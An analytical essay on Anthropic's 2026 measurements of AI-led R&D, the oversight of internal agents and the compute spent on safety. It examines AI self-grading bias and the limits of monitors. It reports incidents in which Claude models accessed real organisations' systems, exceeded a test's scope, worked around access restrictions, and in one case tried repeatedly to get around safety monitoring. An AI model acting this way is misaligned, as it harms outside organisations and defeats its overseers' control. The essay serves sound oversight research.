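Suppose that employees choose the correct level 59% of the time and are otherwise one level too high or too low, equally often. A perfect judge would agree with them 59% of the time, but two employees would agree with each other only about 43% of the time, because they would only sometimes make the same mistake.

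Now suppose employees choose AL3 for 59% of work and split the rest evenly between AL2 and AL4, regardless of what the work is. A judge that always answered "AL3" without reading anything would also agree with them 59% of the time. Two employees would again agree 43% of the time. Both judges would always be within one level of the employee.

Anthropic's judge put 26% of the work at AL4, so it doesn't answer "AL3" every time. But any rater who stays near the middle of a scale will tend to agree with people whose ratings scatter around the middle.

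*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more formal way to decide whether a large language model (LLM) can replace human raters. Several people and the model rate the same modest sample. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person did. Anthropic's judge might well pass, because it matches employees far better than they match each other. But the test uses the other people's ratings as the standard, and that standard isn't very high when employees agree only 35% of the time.

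Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. The models could sometimes replace people, but how well the same model judged depended on the prompt. Anthropic's 59% therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and the company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed either.

### Why employees disagree with each other

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how people work. One engineer might hand every pipeline failure to Claude, while a colleague works through each one step by step. The first would rate pipeline debugging AL4 and the second AL3, and both would be right about their own work. In that case the judge has an advantage over either engineer, because it can read the records of many people's work before choosing a level for the whole category.

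Some of the rest probably comes from the definitions. Two employees who understand "close direction" differently can watch the same repair and rate it differently. The judge can't resolve this by reading more evidence. It can only apply one interpretation consistently, which helps in following a trend but doesn't show that most people would choose that interpretation.

Employees may also misjudge their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

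That survey asked for broader judgements than a rating of one's own area, where employees have much better information. Still, when the judge and an employee disagree, the employee is not necessarily right.

### The line that decides the 26%

Most rating errors don't affect the headline figure of 26%. Because nothing is at AL5, nearly all the errors that could change it are confusions between AL3 and AL4. These errors are off by exactly one level, so they all count as successes in the 97% figure.

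A small bias in how the judge separates AL3 from AL4 would change the AL4 share a lot, because so much of the work is just below AL4. The next table assumes that 91% of the work belongs at AL3 or AL4 and that the judge reports 26% at AL4. It shows what the correct AL4 share would be if the judge made various mistakes.

| The judge's mistake | Correct share at AL4 | Share of all work the judge misrates |
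|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0% |
| Raises 10% of AL3 work to AL4 | 19% | 7% |
| Raises 20% of AL3 work to AL4 | 10% | 16% |
| Gets 10% wrong in each direction | 21% | 9% |
| Lowers 10% of AL4 work to AL3 | 29% | 3% |

A judge that rated a fifth of AL3 work too high would more than double the headline figure, even though it would still rate 84% of all work correctly.

Even an unbiased judge would inflate the figure somewhat, because there is much more AL3 work to rate too high by mistake than AL4 work to rate too low. If the judge misrated 10% of the work at each of these levels, the correct share would be 21%.

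The February figure is some evidence that the judge was not rating AL3 work as AL4 at random. If half of the work that month was at AL3, a judge that rated a random tenth of it as AL4 would have reported at least 5% at AL4, but Anthropic reported under 1%. Random errors on that scale are therefore unlikely in either month, assuming the company used the same judge for both.

It is harder to rule out a judge that sets its threshold too low. Such a judge would overrate only cases that fall just short, such as repairs where Claude did almost everything but an engineer chose the approach. There may have been few of these in February and many by August, in which case the ratings would be almost right at the start of the series and much too high at the end.

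### Claude grading Claude

Claude does much of the work being rated, a Claude agent gathers the evidence about it, and another Claude assigns the level. Anthropic acknowledges that the Claude assigning the level could make the same errors as the model it is checking.

Suppose an engineer works out why a pipeline failed while talking to a colleague, then tells Claude in a private session which file to repair. Claude's write-up explains the cause and the fix but leaves out the conversation. The research agent finds the write-up and reports that Claude diagnosed and repaired the fault. From this report, the judge chooses AL4, when the correct level was probably AL3.

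Any judge might make this mistake, because the crucial evidence is missing. But a sceptical person might wonder how Claude knew to go straight to the right file. If the explanation seems natural to a second Claude for the same reasons it seemed natural to the first, the second is less likely to ask that question. Adding more checks by Claude models would therefore help less than adding the same number of independent checks.

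Language models also tend to give their own output higher marks than it deserves, a bias called self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less prone to this bias and sometimes more so. Anthropic therefore can't assume that the next Claude model's ratings will be less biased.

The bias seems to come partly from familiarity. Language models tend to rate text higher when it is predictable to them, and a model's own writing is very predictable to it. The bias can extend to other models from the same family, which have had similar training. Some models, however, show little sign of it.

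In these studies, judges mostly rate how good a piece of work is, whereas Anthropic asks how much of the work Claude did. A judge could overrate Claude's code and still report correctly that an engineer had directed every step. The bias would matter more if the judge saw Claude's contribution as the main part of the task and the engineer's corrections as minor. That seems plausible, but research on marking essays or answers doesn't establish it.

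A polished result can also hide poor work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a test in which AI models were asked to design a bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center built an automated judge for its benchmark but concluded that it still needed human judges. Anthropic's judge could be misled in a similar way when the main record of a task is Claude's own tidy summary.

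The comparison with employees is the best evidence against a serious bias of this kind, because employees don't share Claude's training. The judge and the employee chose different levels 41% of the time, but the direction of these disagreements matters more here than their number. If the judge's level was higher in half of them, there would be little sign of favouritism, but if it was higher in three quarters, the 26% would be hard to defend.

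### Ways to check the judge

One remedy is to give the same evidence to another company's model, which would be cheap and should expose any bias toward Claude's work. Park lists a check of the judge, by a third party or by another company's model, among the requirements for outside verification of the index. Anthropic might not want to send its internal records to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers.

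The second model would not be fully independent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and researchers have found that more capable models make more similar errors. Both models would also read only the evidence Claude had selected, so neither would see the engineer's conversation about the pipeline.

People outside the company could avoid that problem by re-rating a random sample of categories from the original records and interviewing the staff who did the work. They wouldn't need to repeat all 378 ratings. If every category had the same weight, about 98 would be at AL4, so they could check all of those and a random hundred from AL3.

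Two results from this exercise would be enough to correct the headline figure of 26%: the share of the judge's AL4 ratings that the outsiders agree with, and the share of its AL3 ratings that they think should have been AL4. If those shares were 80% and 5%, the corrected figure would be about 24% (0.80 × 26% plus 0.05 × 65%). Anthropic could publish the same two shares from its employees' ratings, which would be a much better check on the 26% than agreement across the whole scale.

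Anthropic's commitment is less specific than any of these remedies. The outside evaluators it plans to bring in would have the access they need to re-rate a sample. But monitoring the index could mean little more than confirming that Anthropic had followed its own method. If so, the evaluators would reproduce the judge's biases along with its ratings.

Access to the confidential evidence would not settle every disagreement. In its October assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI R&D at Anthropic, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Publishing a table of how often outside raters moved work from AL4 to AL3 would hardly help those developers.

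## From under 1% to 26% in six months

杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that Claude led under 1% of the work in Anthropic's task basket (the share at AL4) in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 64% of the work was at AL3 and none was at AL5. 杨 gives no February figures for the levels other than AL4. Those figures matter because work at AL3 in February had to move up only one level to reach AL4, while work at AL2 had to move up two.

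Over the six months, Claude came to take the lead on about another quarter of the work. This is a more useful description of the change than a multiple, which depends heavily on what "under 1%" means. The rise was about 29-fold if the February share was 0.9%, and 130-fold if it was 0.2%.

### The models that arrived in between

Anthropic's staff used different Claude models over the period. AI Stats, a benchmark-tracking site, gives release dates for most of that period's models. Claude Opus 4.8 must have come out shortly before Mythos 5, since *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* calls Opus 4.8 Anthropic's previous flagship. Opus 5 was already available on 1 September, when, as R&D World reports, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

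| Month in 2026 | Public releases | Evidence from inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Claude leads under 1% of AI R&D work |
| March | | Researchers estimate that Mythos Preview makes them 4 times as productive |
| April | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview speeds up training code 52 times in a test |
| May | Opus 4.8 (by early June) | Claude succeeds on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks |
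| June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | |
| July and August | Opus 5 (by the end of August) | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D work in August |

Staff could use each model by its public release date at the latest, and may have had it earlier. Researchers were giving opinions on Mythos Preview in March, weeks before its release, and some staff may have had Mythos 5.1 in August. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 except that it refuses some requests and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, so Anthropic's researchers presumably used Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5.

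The August reading of the index appears to be the latest, although 杨 reports that Anthropic wants to keep publishing its measurements. A month after the September announcement, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still used the same figure. Kaplan released data in December, but they were about pretraining loss. A new reading would be especially informative because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 seem to be a large improvement. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which agents do scientific research, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5.

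### Which work reached "leads"

Anthropic's September measurements give a total for AL4 but don't break it down by kind of work. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, is the best guide to the work Claude was leading, and describes several projects that fit AL4. Anthropic wrote there that in engineering, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method", which is close to a definition of AL4.

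In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is why nobody had done it.

The clearest example from research is an AI safety project in which a group of Claude agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored attempts by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents, who designed every experiment themselves, closed 97%.

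But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Unlike much research, the problem also had a numerical score, which made it unusually convenient for an agent because it could try an idea, check the score and try again.

Claude did worse when it had to decide what to measure. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its June release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks.

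The position was similar in the autumn, when AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, according to Globaia's summary of METR's later assessment. It could not yet do much on its own in the parts of training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with AL4, where a person still supervises, but most of the 26% is probably engineering and well-defined experiments, with little of it in choosing what to study.

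### How steady progress can produce a jump

Each category has a single level, so a modest improvement can move many categories into AL4 at once if they were just below the threshold.

A hypothetical lab does 100 equally weighted kinds of work. It rates a kind of work AL4 once Claude finishes at least 70% of the tasks in it without human intervention. At the start, one kind of work is rated AL4. Another 25 are between 60% and 70%, 12 are between 50% and 60%, and the other 62 are lower. The lab then adopts two new models, each of which raises the percentage by 10 points in every kind of work.

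| | Improvement in each kind of work | Share at AL4 | Rise in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 1% | |
| After the first new model | 10 points | 26% | 25 points |
| After the second new model | 10 points | 38% | 12 points |

The two models are equally large improvements, but the first adds twice as much to the headline figure. A reader who saw only the last two columns would think the first model was a breakthrough and that progress then slowed.

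The share can also speed up when ability improves at the same rate every month. Suppose that the difficulty of different kinds of work follows a bell curve, with a few easy kinds, a few very hard ones and most in the middle. The share at AL4 is then

S(t) = Φ((a(t) − μ) / σ)

where a(t) is Claude's ability in month t, μ is the average difficulty, σ is how widely difficulty varies, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Going from 1% to 26% requires ability to rise by about 1.7σ. If it rises by the same amount every month, the share from February to August would be 1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%. (These are invented figures, not Anthropic's monthly readings.) The share would rise by one point in the first month and by eight in the last, although Claude improved no faster.

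Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's jump was partly of this kind. Anthropic reported in June that its staff had been correcting Claude, redirecting it or taking over mid-task at a steadily falling rate for a year. How often staff intervene is close to what separates AL3 from AL4, and that rate was falling long before February, when almost nothing was at AL4. METR's tests were also consistent with Mythos 5 being a "roughly on-trend" advance.

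Anthropic says that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after six months. This is a large increase, but much smaller than going from under 1% to 26% of all AI R&D work in the same amount of time.

The 26% reflects a real change despite the threshold effect. An engineer who used to direct every step of a repair and now only approves the result has a different job, even if Claude became good enough gradually. But the threshold effect makes the steepness of the rise poor evidence of how quickly Claude is improving.

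### What Anthropic's earlier evidence adds

The internal figures in *When AI builds itself* cover different periods from the index, and most end in April or May. They are still useful because they measure different things from the index and have different weaknesses.

The claim that Claude writes over 80% of merged code is one of the more reliable ones. It covers code that goes into production, and it is probably conservative, because Anthropic's system misses some of the lines Claude wrote and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders included scripts and experimental code when they put the share at 90% or more.

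But Claude's share of the code can't show the change the index is meant to capture, because Claude may write nearly all of the code at both AL3 and AL4. That share also has little room left to rise. In August, the company was still describing it as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The volume of code is more informative about timing. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The typical engineer's eightfold increase, which Anthropic says overstates the gain in productivity, compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. (The opening of *When AI builds itself* gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which can't be quite the same calculation.)

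In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams on how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, counting only projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* gives some idea of what a true fourfold gain would imply.

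The poll came only a month after the index showed Claude leading under 1% of the work. Even if the researchers were exaggerating by a factor of two, they were getting a lot of help from a model they were mostly still directing closely. Productivity can therefore rise a lot even when little of the work is done at AL4.

The measure closest to the index is Claude's success rate in coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026, so it must have been about 26% in November 2025. The match with the index's 26% is a coincidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* dates the sharp part of this rise to early 2026, about when the index begins.

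A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. If the success rate rises from a quarter to three quarters, an engineer who had to stay closely involved can reasonably hand over the task and look at the result. A rise like this would move a kind of work from AL3 to AL4.

But a Claude model classifies which sessions succeeded, and one also assigns the levels in the index. Anthropic also warns that the rate can fluctuate in the short term as staff give Claude different tasks. If engineers learned to avoid the requests Claude handles badly, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the model.

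### Tests that hold the task fixed

Two of Anthropic's tests avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks. The training-code test is scored with a timer and a set of correctness checks, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's assessment of its own work. The average speedup on that test had reached about 52 times by April 2026.

The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup in real training. Code with an obvious flaw might allow a 50-fold speedup, while well-written code might allow hardly any. The comparison between models is still fair because they all started from the same code.

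The other is the next-step test on 129 moments before a researcher's detour. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice about 66 times (51%), and the best model of April 2026 did so about 83 times (64%). If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 30. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been good. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of them, which suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude. The result also shows that Claude is much better at avoiding a researcher's mistakes than at improving on a researcher's good decisions, which it would have to do to lead the research.

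### What caused the rise?

Better models certainly explain part of the increase. The timed test shows a large improvement that neither new working habits nor a lenient judge could have produced. Its results end in April, but METR found that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Mythos Preview, so the models were still improving in June. This evidence doesn't show how many of the roughly 25 percentage points came from better models.

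Staff were also learning to delegate. In research on Claude Code users, Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows more about the subject. Over seven months, these users also moved towards handing Claude whole jobs, such as deploying software or analysing data. Anthropic's engineers may have moved some work from AL3 to AL4 in the same way, by giving Claude a goal instead of a series of steps.

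Employees' tools were also changing, and there isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of new tools from that of delegation or better models. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the arrival of more productive hires can't be the whole explanation. But new tools often include new models, and people delegate more when a model becomes more reliable.

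Rating drift is hard to rule out, even if Anthropic used the same judge model every month, because the records were changing. Agents now take part in Slack conversations and write up their own work, so the August records probably contain much more of Claude's account of events than the February ones. If Claude's write-ups tend to leave out people's contributions, the ratings would rise even if the division of work had stayed the same.

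Data on how people spend their time would help distinguish a real change from rating drift. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) includes researchers' use of time among its proposed metrics. If Claude really took on a quarter of the work, the people who used to direct it step by step should now spend much less time doing so. If that time had hardly changed, rating drift would be a more likely explanation. But these data would not show whether the change came from better models or from more willingness to delegate.

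To separate those two, Anthropic could give some randomly chosen staff Opus 4.6, February's new model, for a few weeks while they kept their current tools and habits. If the index came out at 12% for this group and 26% for everyone else, newer models would account for 14 points of the rise, and tools, delegation and rating drift together for about 11. The experiment would probably slightly overstate the models' share, because staff have built their current tools around newer versions of Claude, and Opus 4.6 might do worse with them than with tools made for it.

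## Measuring the oversight of AI agents

Work at AL4 has a human supervisor by definition, but the R&D Automation Index doesn't measure how closely that work is supervised. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, far more than the company has staff, so software has to do most of the monitoring. Anthropic's second measurement covers how well that software and the people behind it can "oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take".

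### Coverage, review latency and escalation

Wheatley points out that one request from a person can set off a great deal of activity, because agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. Park lists three quantities that Anthropic proposes to report about this activity: coverage, the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor; review latency, the time between an action and its review; and the escalation rate, how often a case goes on to a person. Anthropic also reports how often a monitor blocks an action.

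Besides the online monitor, which can block an action before it takes effect, Anthropic has an offline monitor that reads records of agents' work afterwards and flags some for review. If the agent repairing a data pipeline tried to delete a month of data that it mistook for duplicates, the online monitor could prevent the loss, while the offline monitor could only alert someone to it. It would then matter a lot whether the alert came a minute or a week later.

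Anthropic's figures mix months and weeks, so the last column below converts them to days.

| What happened | Anthropic's figure | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' decisions that the online monitor checked | more than 1 billion in August | about 32 million |
| Decisions that it blocked | about 1 in 47,000 | about 700 |
| Records that the offline monitor flagged | about 100,000 a week | about 14,000 |
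| Flagged records that reached a person | about 50 a week | about 7 |

The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 of the month's billion decisions. If 30,000 agents working around the clock made all those decisions, each made roughly 1,000 a day, and the monitor blocked each one about twice in three months. After the offline monitor's check, people read roughly one in 2,000 of the flagged records.

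Anthropic cautions that these figures come from a single platform and that it has only months of experience with this kind of oversight. The "100% coverage" figure therefore doesn't include agents running elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that offline monitoring had expanded to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents. The company was also still building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Coverage across the whole company was therefore probably below 100%.

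The second limit matters because the worst failures may be rare. A failure that happens once a year on average has about a 60% chance of not happening in any given six months, so a clean record over a few months is weak evidence about such failures.

### What a low block rate means

A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that Anthropic's agents hardly ever attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of the harmful things they attempt. The rate depends on three unknown quantities:

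b = pd + (1 − p)f

Here b is the block rate, the share of all actions that the monitor blocks, and p is the share of actions that are harmful. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Knowing b alone is not enough to work out p, d or f.

Each row of the next table uses invented numbers that would produce 21,000 blocks among a billion actions.

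| Blocks that stopped something harmful | Detection rate | Harmful actions that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 (a tenth of them) | 99% | about 20 |
| 21,000 (all of them) | 99% | about 200 |
| 2,100 | 10% | about 19,000 |
| 21,000 | 10% | about 190,000 |

The last row describes a far more dangerous company than the first, but both would publish the same block rate.

Even if every block was a mistake, the monitor interrupted harmless work only about once in 47,000 actions. A low rate of false alarms is useful because people tend to ignore or switch off an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. But making a monitor less likely to block actions usually reduces detections as well as false alarms, so such a low block rate makes it more important to know the detection rate.

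Changes in the block rate would also be hard to interpret. Suppose agents began to double-check their work and took twice as many actions, with all the extra actions being harmless. If nearly all the blocked actions had been harmful, the block rate would fall by almost half, even though the agents attempted just as much harm as before. If Anthropic made the monitor stricter, the rate would rise even if the agents behaved the same way.

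A published detection rate would fix much of this. Park lists one, for known kinds of misbehaviour, among the requirements for outside verification. To estimate it, a lab could give the monitor actions known to be harmful, in a simulation, and count how many it blocks. If the monitor blocked all of 300 varied cases, its detection rate for cases of that kind would very likely be above 99%.

Anthropic has published a figure like this for its automated code reviewer. In a test on past code changes, the reviewer spotted about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website, claude.ai. Anthropic reasonably presented this as a success, because its engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Nobody could have worked out that share from how often the reviewer objects to code changes.

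Realistic test cases are hard to find, because cases that people write by hand include only the misbehaviour they thought of. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests another source. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that models could cheat on. In cybersecurity simulations, the model attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

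The monitor's detection rate against that model would be much more informative than its block rate on ordinary agents, but would still be an imperfect guide to how well the monitor would handle a more capable model, which might misbehave in new ways.

### How much people can read

If a person needed ten minutes to read each of the 100,000 records flagged in a week, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time. That is about 12% of Anthropic's workforce, which is more than 3,500 employees according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some filtering is unavoidable, so it matters whether the 50 records that reach a person are the ones that most need review.

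Anthropic could test this by having people read a random sample of the records that the filter screens out. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be fairly confident that less than 1% of all the records it screens out were serious. But 1% would still be about 1,000 records a week, or 20 times as many as people now see. To be equally confident that the filter was missing fewer than 50 serious records a week, they would need to read about 6,000 and find nothing serious.

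Problems can also go unfixed after they reach a person. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the monitors flagged, and problems began to arise faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of those in use. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

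These were training tasks rather than agents' actions, but the same shortage of human attention affects agents. Wilmers and colleagues concluded in October that human attention was the bottleneck for what Anthropic's agents could produce. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the study's evidence includes data on AI use and on employees' output and calendars, as well as surveys and 17 in-depth interviews.

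In March, all of Anthropic's agents combined worked more hours than its employees for the first time. As 华尔街见闻 notes, the six-to-one ratio for August covers only agents that employees direct, not those that run entirely on their own.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in employees' Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions that went to meta-work, such as managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

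More automation hasn't left the staff with less to do. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but even technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) relates the study to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science from the early 1980s. One of its central ideas is that automation gives people different work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less.

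Junior employees have also fallen from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff since early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. 华尔街见闻 adds that the company tripled in size in a year and that its number of technical jobs kept growing. But more of the checking may fall to senior staff, who also have to choose what the agents work on.

Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not, if a waiting agent costs very little. But a company that wants faster results has a strong incentive to supervise less, because an agent that never had to wait could finish in a fifth of the time. People could approve requests without reading them, or let agents go ahead without asking.

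This also makes the escalation rate hard to interpret. If fewer cases reach people next year, agents may have become more reliable, or Anthropic may have become less willing to interrupt them.

### Would these figures have revealed the known incidents?

From July to October 2026, Anthropic published several reports on Claude models that had taken unauthorised or unintended actions on outside systems. These cases are a test of the oversight figures, because useful figures should have given some warning of them.

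The first reports concerned cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a simulated network to find out what it can do. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an evaluation partner's test environment had left them connected.

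Monitoring coverage of 100% on Anthropic's main internal platform would have given no warning, because these evaluations ran elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards.

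It would have been more useful for Anthropic to publish the share of all its agents' actions that it monitored, including those in evaluations. That figure would have been below 100%, which might have prompted someone to ask which actions weren't monitored. Anthropic has since added a system to its internal evaluations that can stop a test in real time and alert a person, and it asks outside testers to monitor their tests continuously. A later coverage figure could include both internal and outside tests.

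Review latency would have been misleading in a different way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The delay was about seven months, but the incident could not have raised the average latency until August, because nobody knew there was anything to review.

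Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but it depends heavily on Claude's judgement. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models in the July incidents had engaged in motivated reasoning, perhaps interpreting signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A Claude model reviewing the records might find the same interpretation persuasive.

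The search also shows why a rate is a poor way to report rare, serious events. Four incidents among 481 million records is fewer than one in 100 million. That rate would round to zero in almost any published percentage, even though Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found much more frequent problems in its cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Because AISI ran the evaluation, Anthropic's internal oversight figures would not have included it.

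Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, far higher than a block rate of 0.002%, but much of the difference comes from counting runs instead of actions. If each run had contained 1,000 actions and each of the nine had included one unauthorised action, the rate would have been about 0.02% of actions. Comparing a lab's figure with anyone else's therefore requires knowing which unit each used.

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October are the closest test of the oversight figures because they came from internal use as well as evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on its access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases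 had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

If any of these actions happened on the monitored platform, they would have counted towards its 100% coverage and still gone ahead. They would not have raised the block rate, which includes only actions a monitor stops. Some might have been among the 50 or so records people read each week, but that total doesn't distinguish a false alarm from a sensitive form that Claude should never have sent.

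For cases like these, a list of confirmed incidents would be more useful than any of the rates. The list could give the severity of each incident, how long it took to find, and whether a monitor or a person found it. Anthropic already publishes reports on such incidents, so it could add the list to its oversight figures with little extra work.

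## Measuring where computing power goes

Anthropic's third measurement is how it divides its compute, particularly how much goes to safety research. Agents can write an experiment in minutes, but it still has to run on chips that other people in the company want. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research needs both ideas worth testing and the chips to test them.

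Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. A lab that halved its R&D compute but kept the same researchers and agents would then progress about 27% more slowly. Tadepalli offers this equation as only one way to model the relationship, but compute clearly matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

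Compute is also easier to check than most of what happens inside a lab, because chips need buildings and electricity, and their suppliers issue invoices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute estimates, from outside, the compute that five large developers use for R&D and for running their models. But a chip draws much the same power whether it is training a more capable model or testing a safeguard, so outsiders need the lab's own records to tell what the work was for.

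### What the 6% and the 12% are shares of

胡 (2026) reports in *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* that Anthropic sorted all the compute it used from 13 to 20 July 2026 by type of job. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-led AI R&D, the part that AI agents carry out. "Safety" probably covers alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), safety testing and model evaluation, which 胡 mentions as work whose share of compute a lab might raise.

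Neither figure is a share of all Anthropic's compute, much of which serves customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes how labs could report their compute, gives an example of the difference.

| Use of compute in Dean and Larsen's example | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, which makes models more capable | 64% |
| R&D with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
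| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the R&D in the second row were safety research, safety would get 4% of the lab's total compute but 6% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68). The match with Anthropic's figure doesn't show that Anthropic divides the rest of its compute this way.

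The 12% is a share of only the R&D compute that agents used, so it leaves out R&D that people carry out themselves. Agents' safety work can't have used more than the 6% of all R&D compute that went to safety, so agents used at most about half of all R&D compute. If they used a fifth, their safety work took 2.4% of the total, and other safety work took the remaining 3.6%.

Safety's larger share of agents' compute might mean that Anthropic directs its agents towards safety, or only that agents' compute excludes most of the largest training runs.

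Sources disagree about what the 12% figure measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven R&D, which would measure how much compute agents use, not how much goes to safety. 胡, 吕 and IT之家 describe it as the safety share of AI-led work.

### What Anthropic left out

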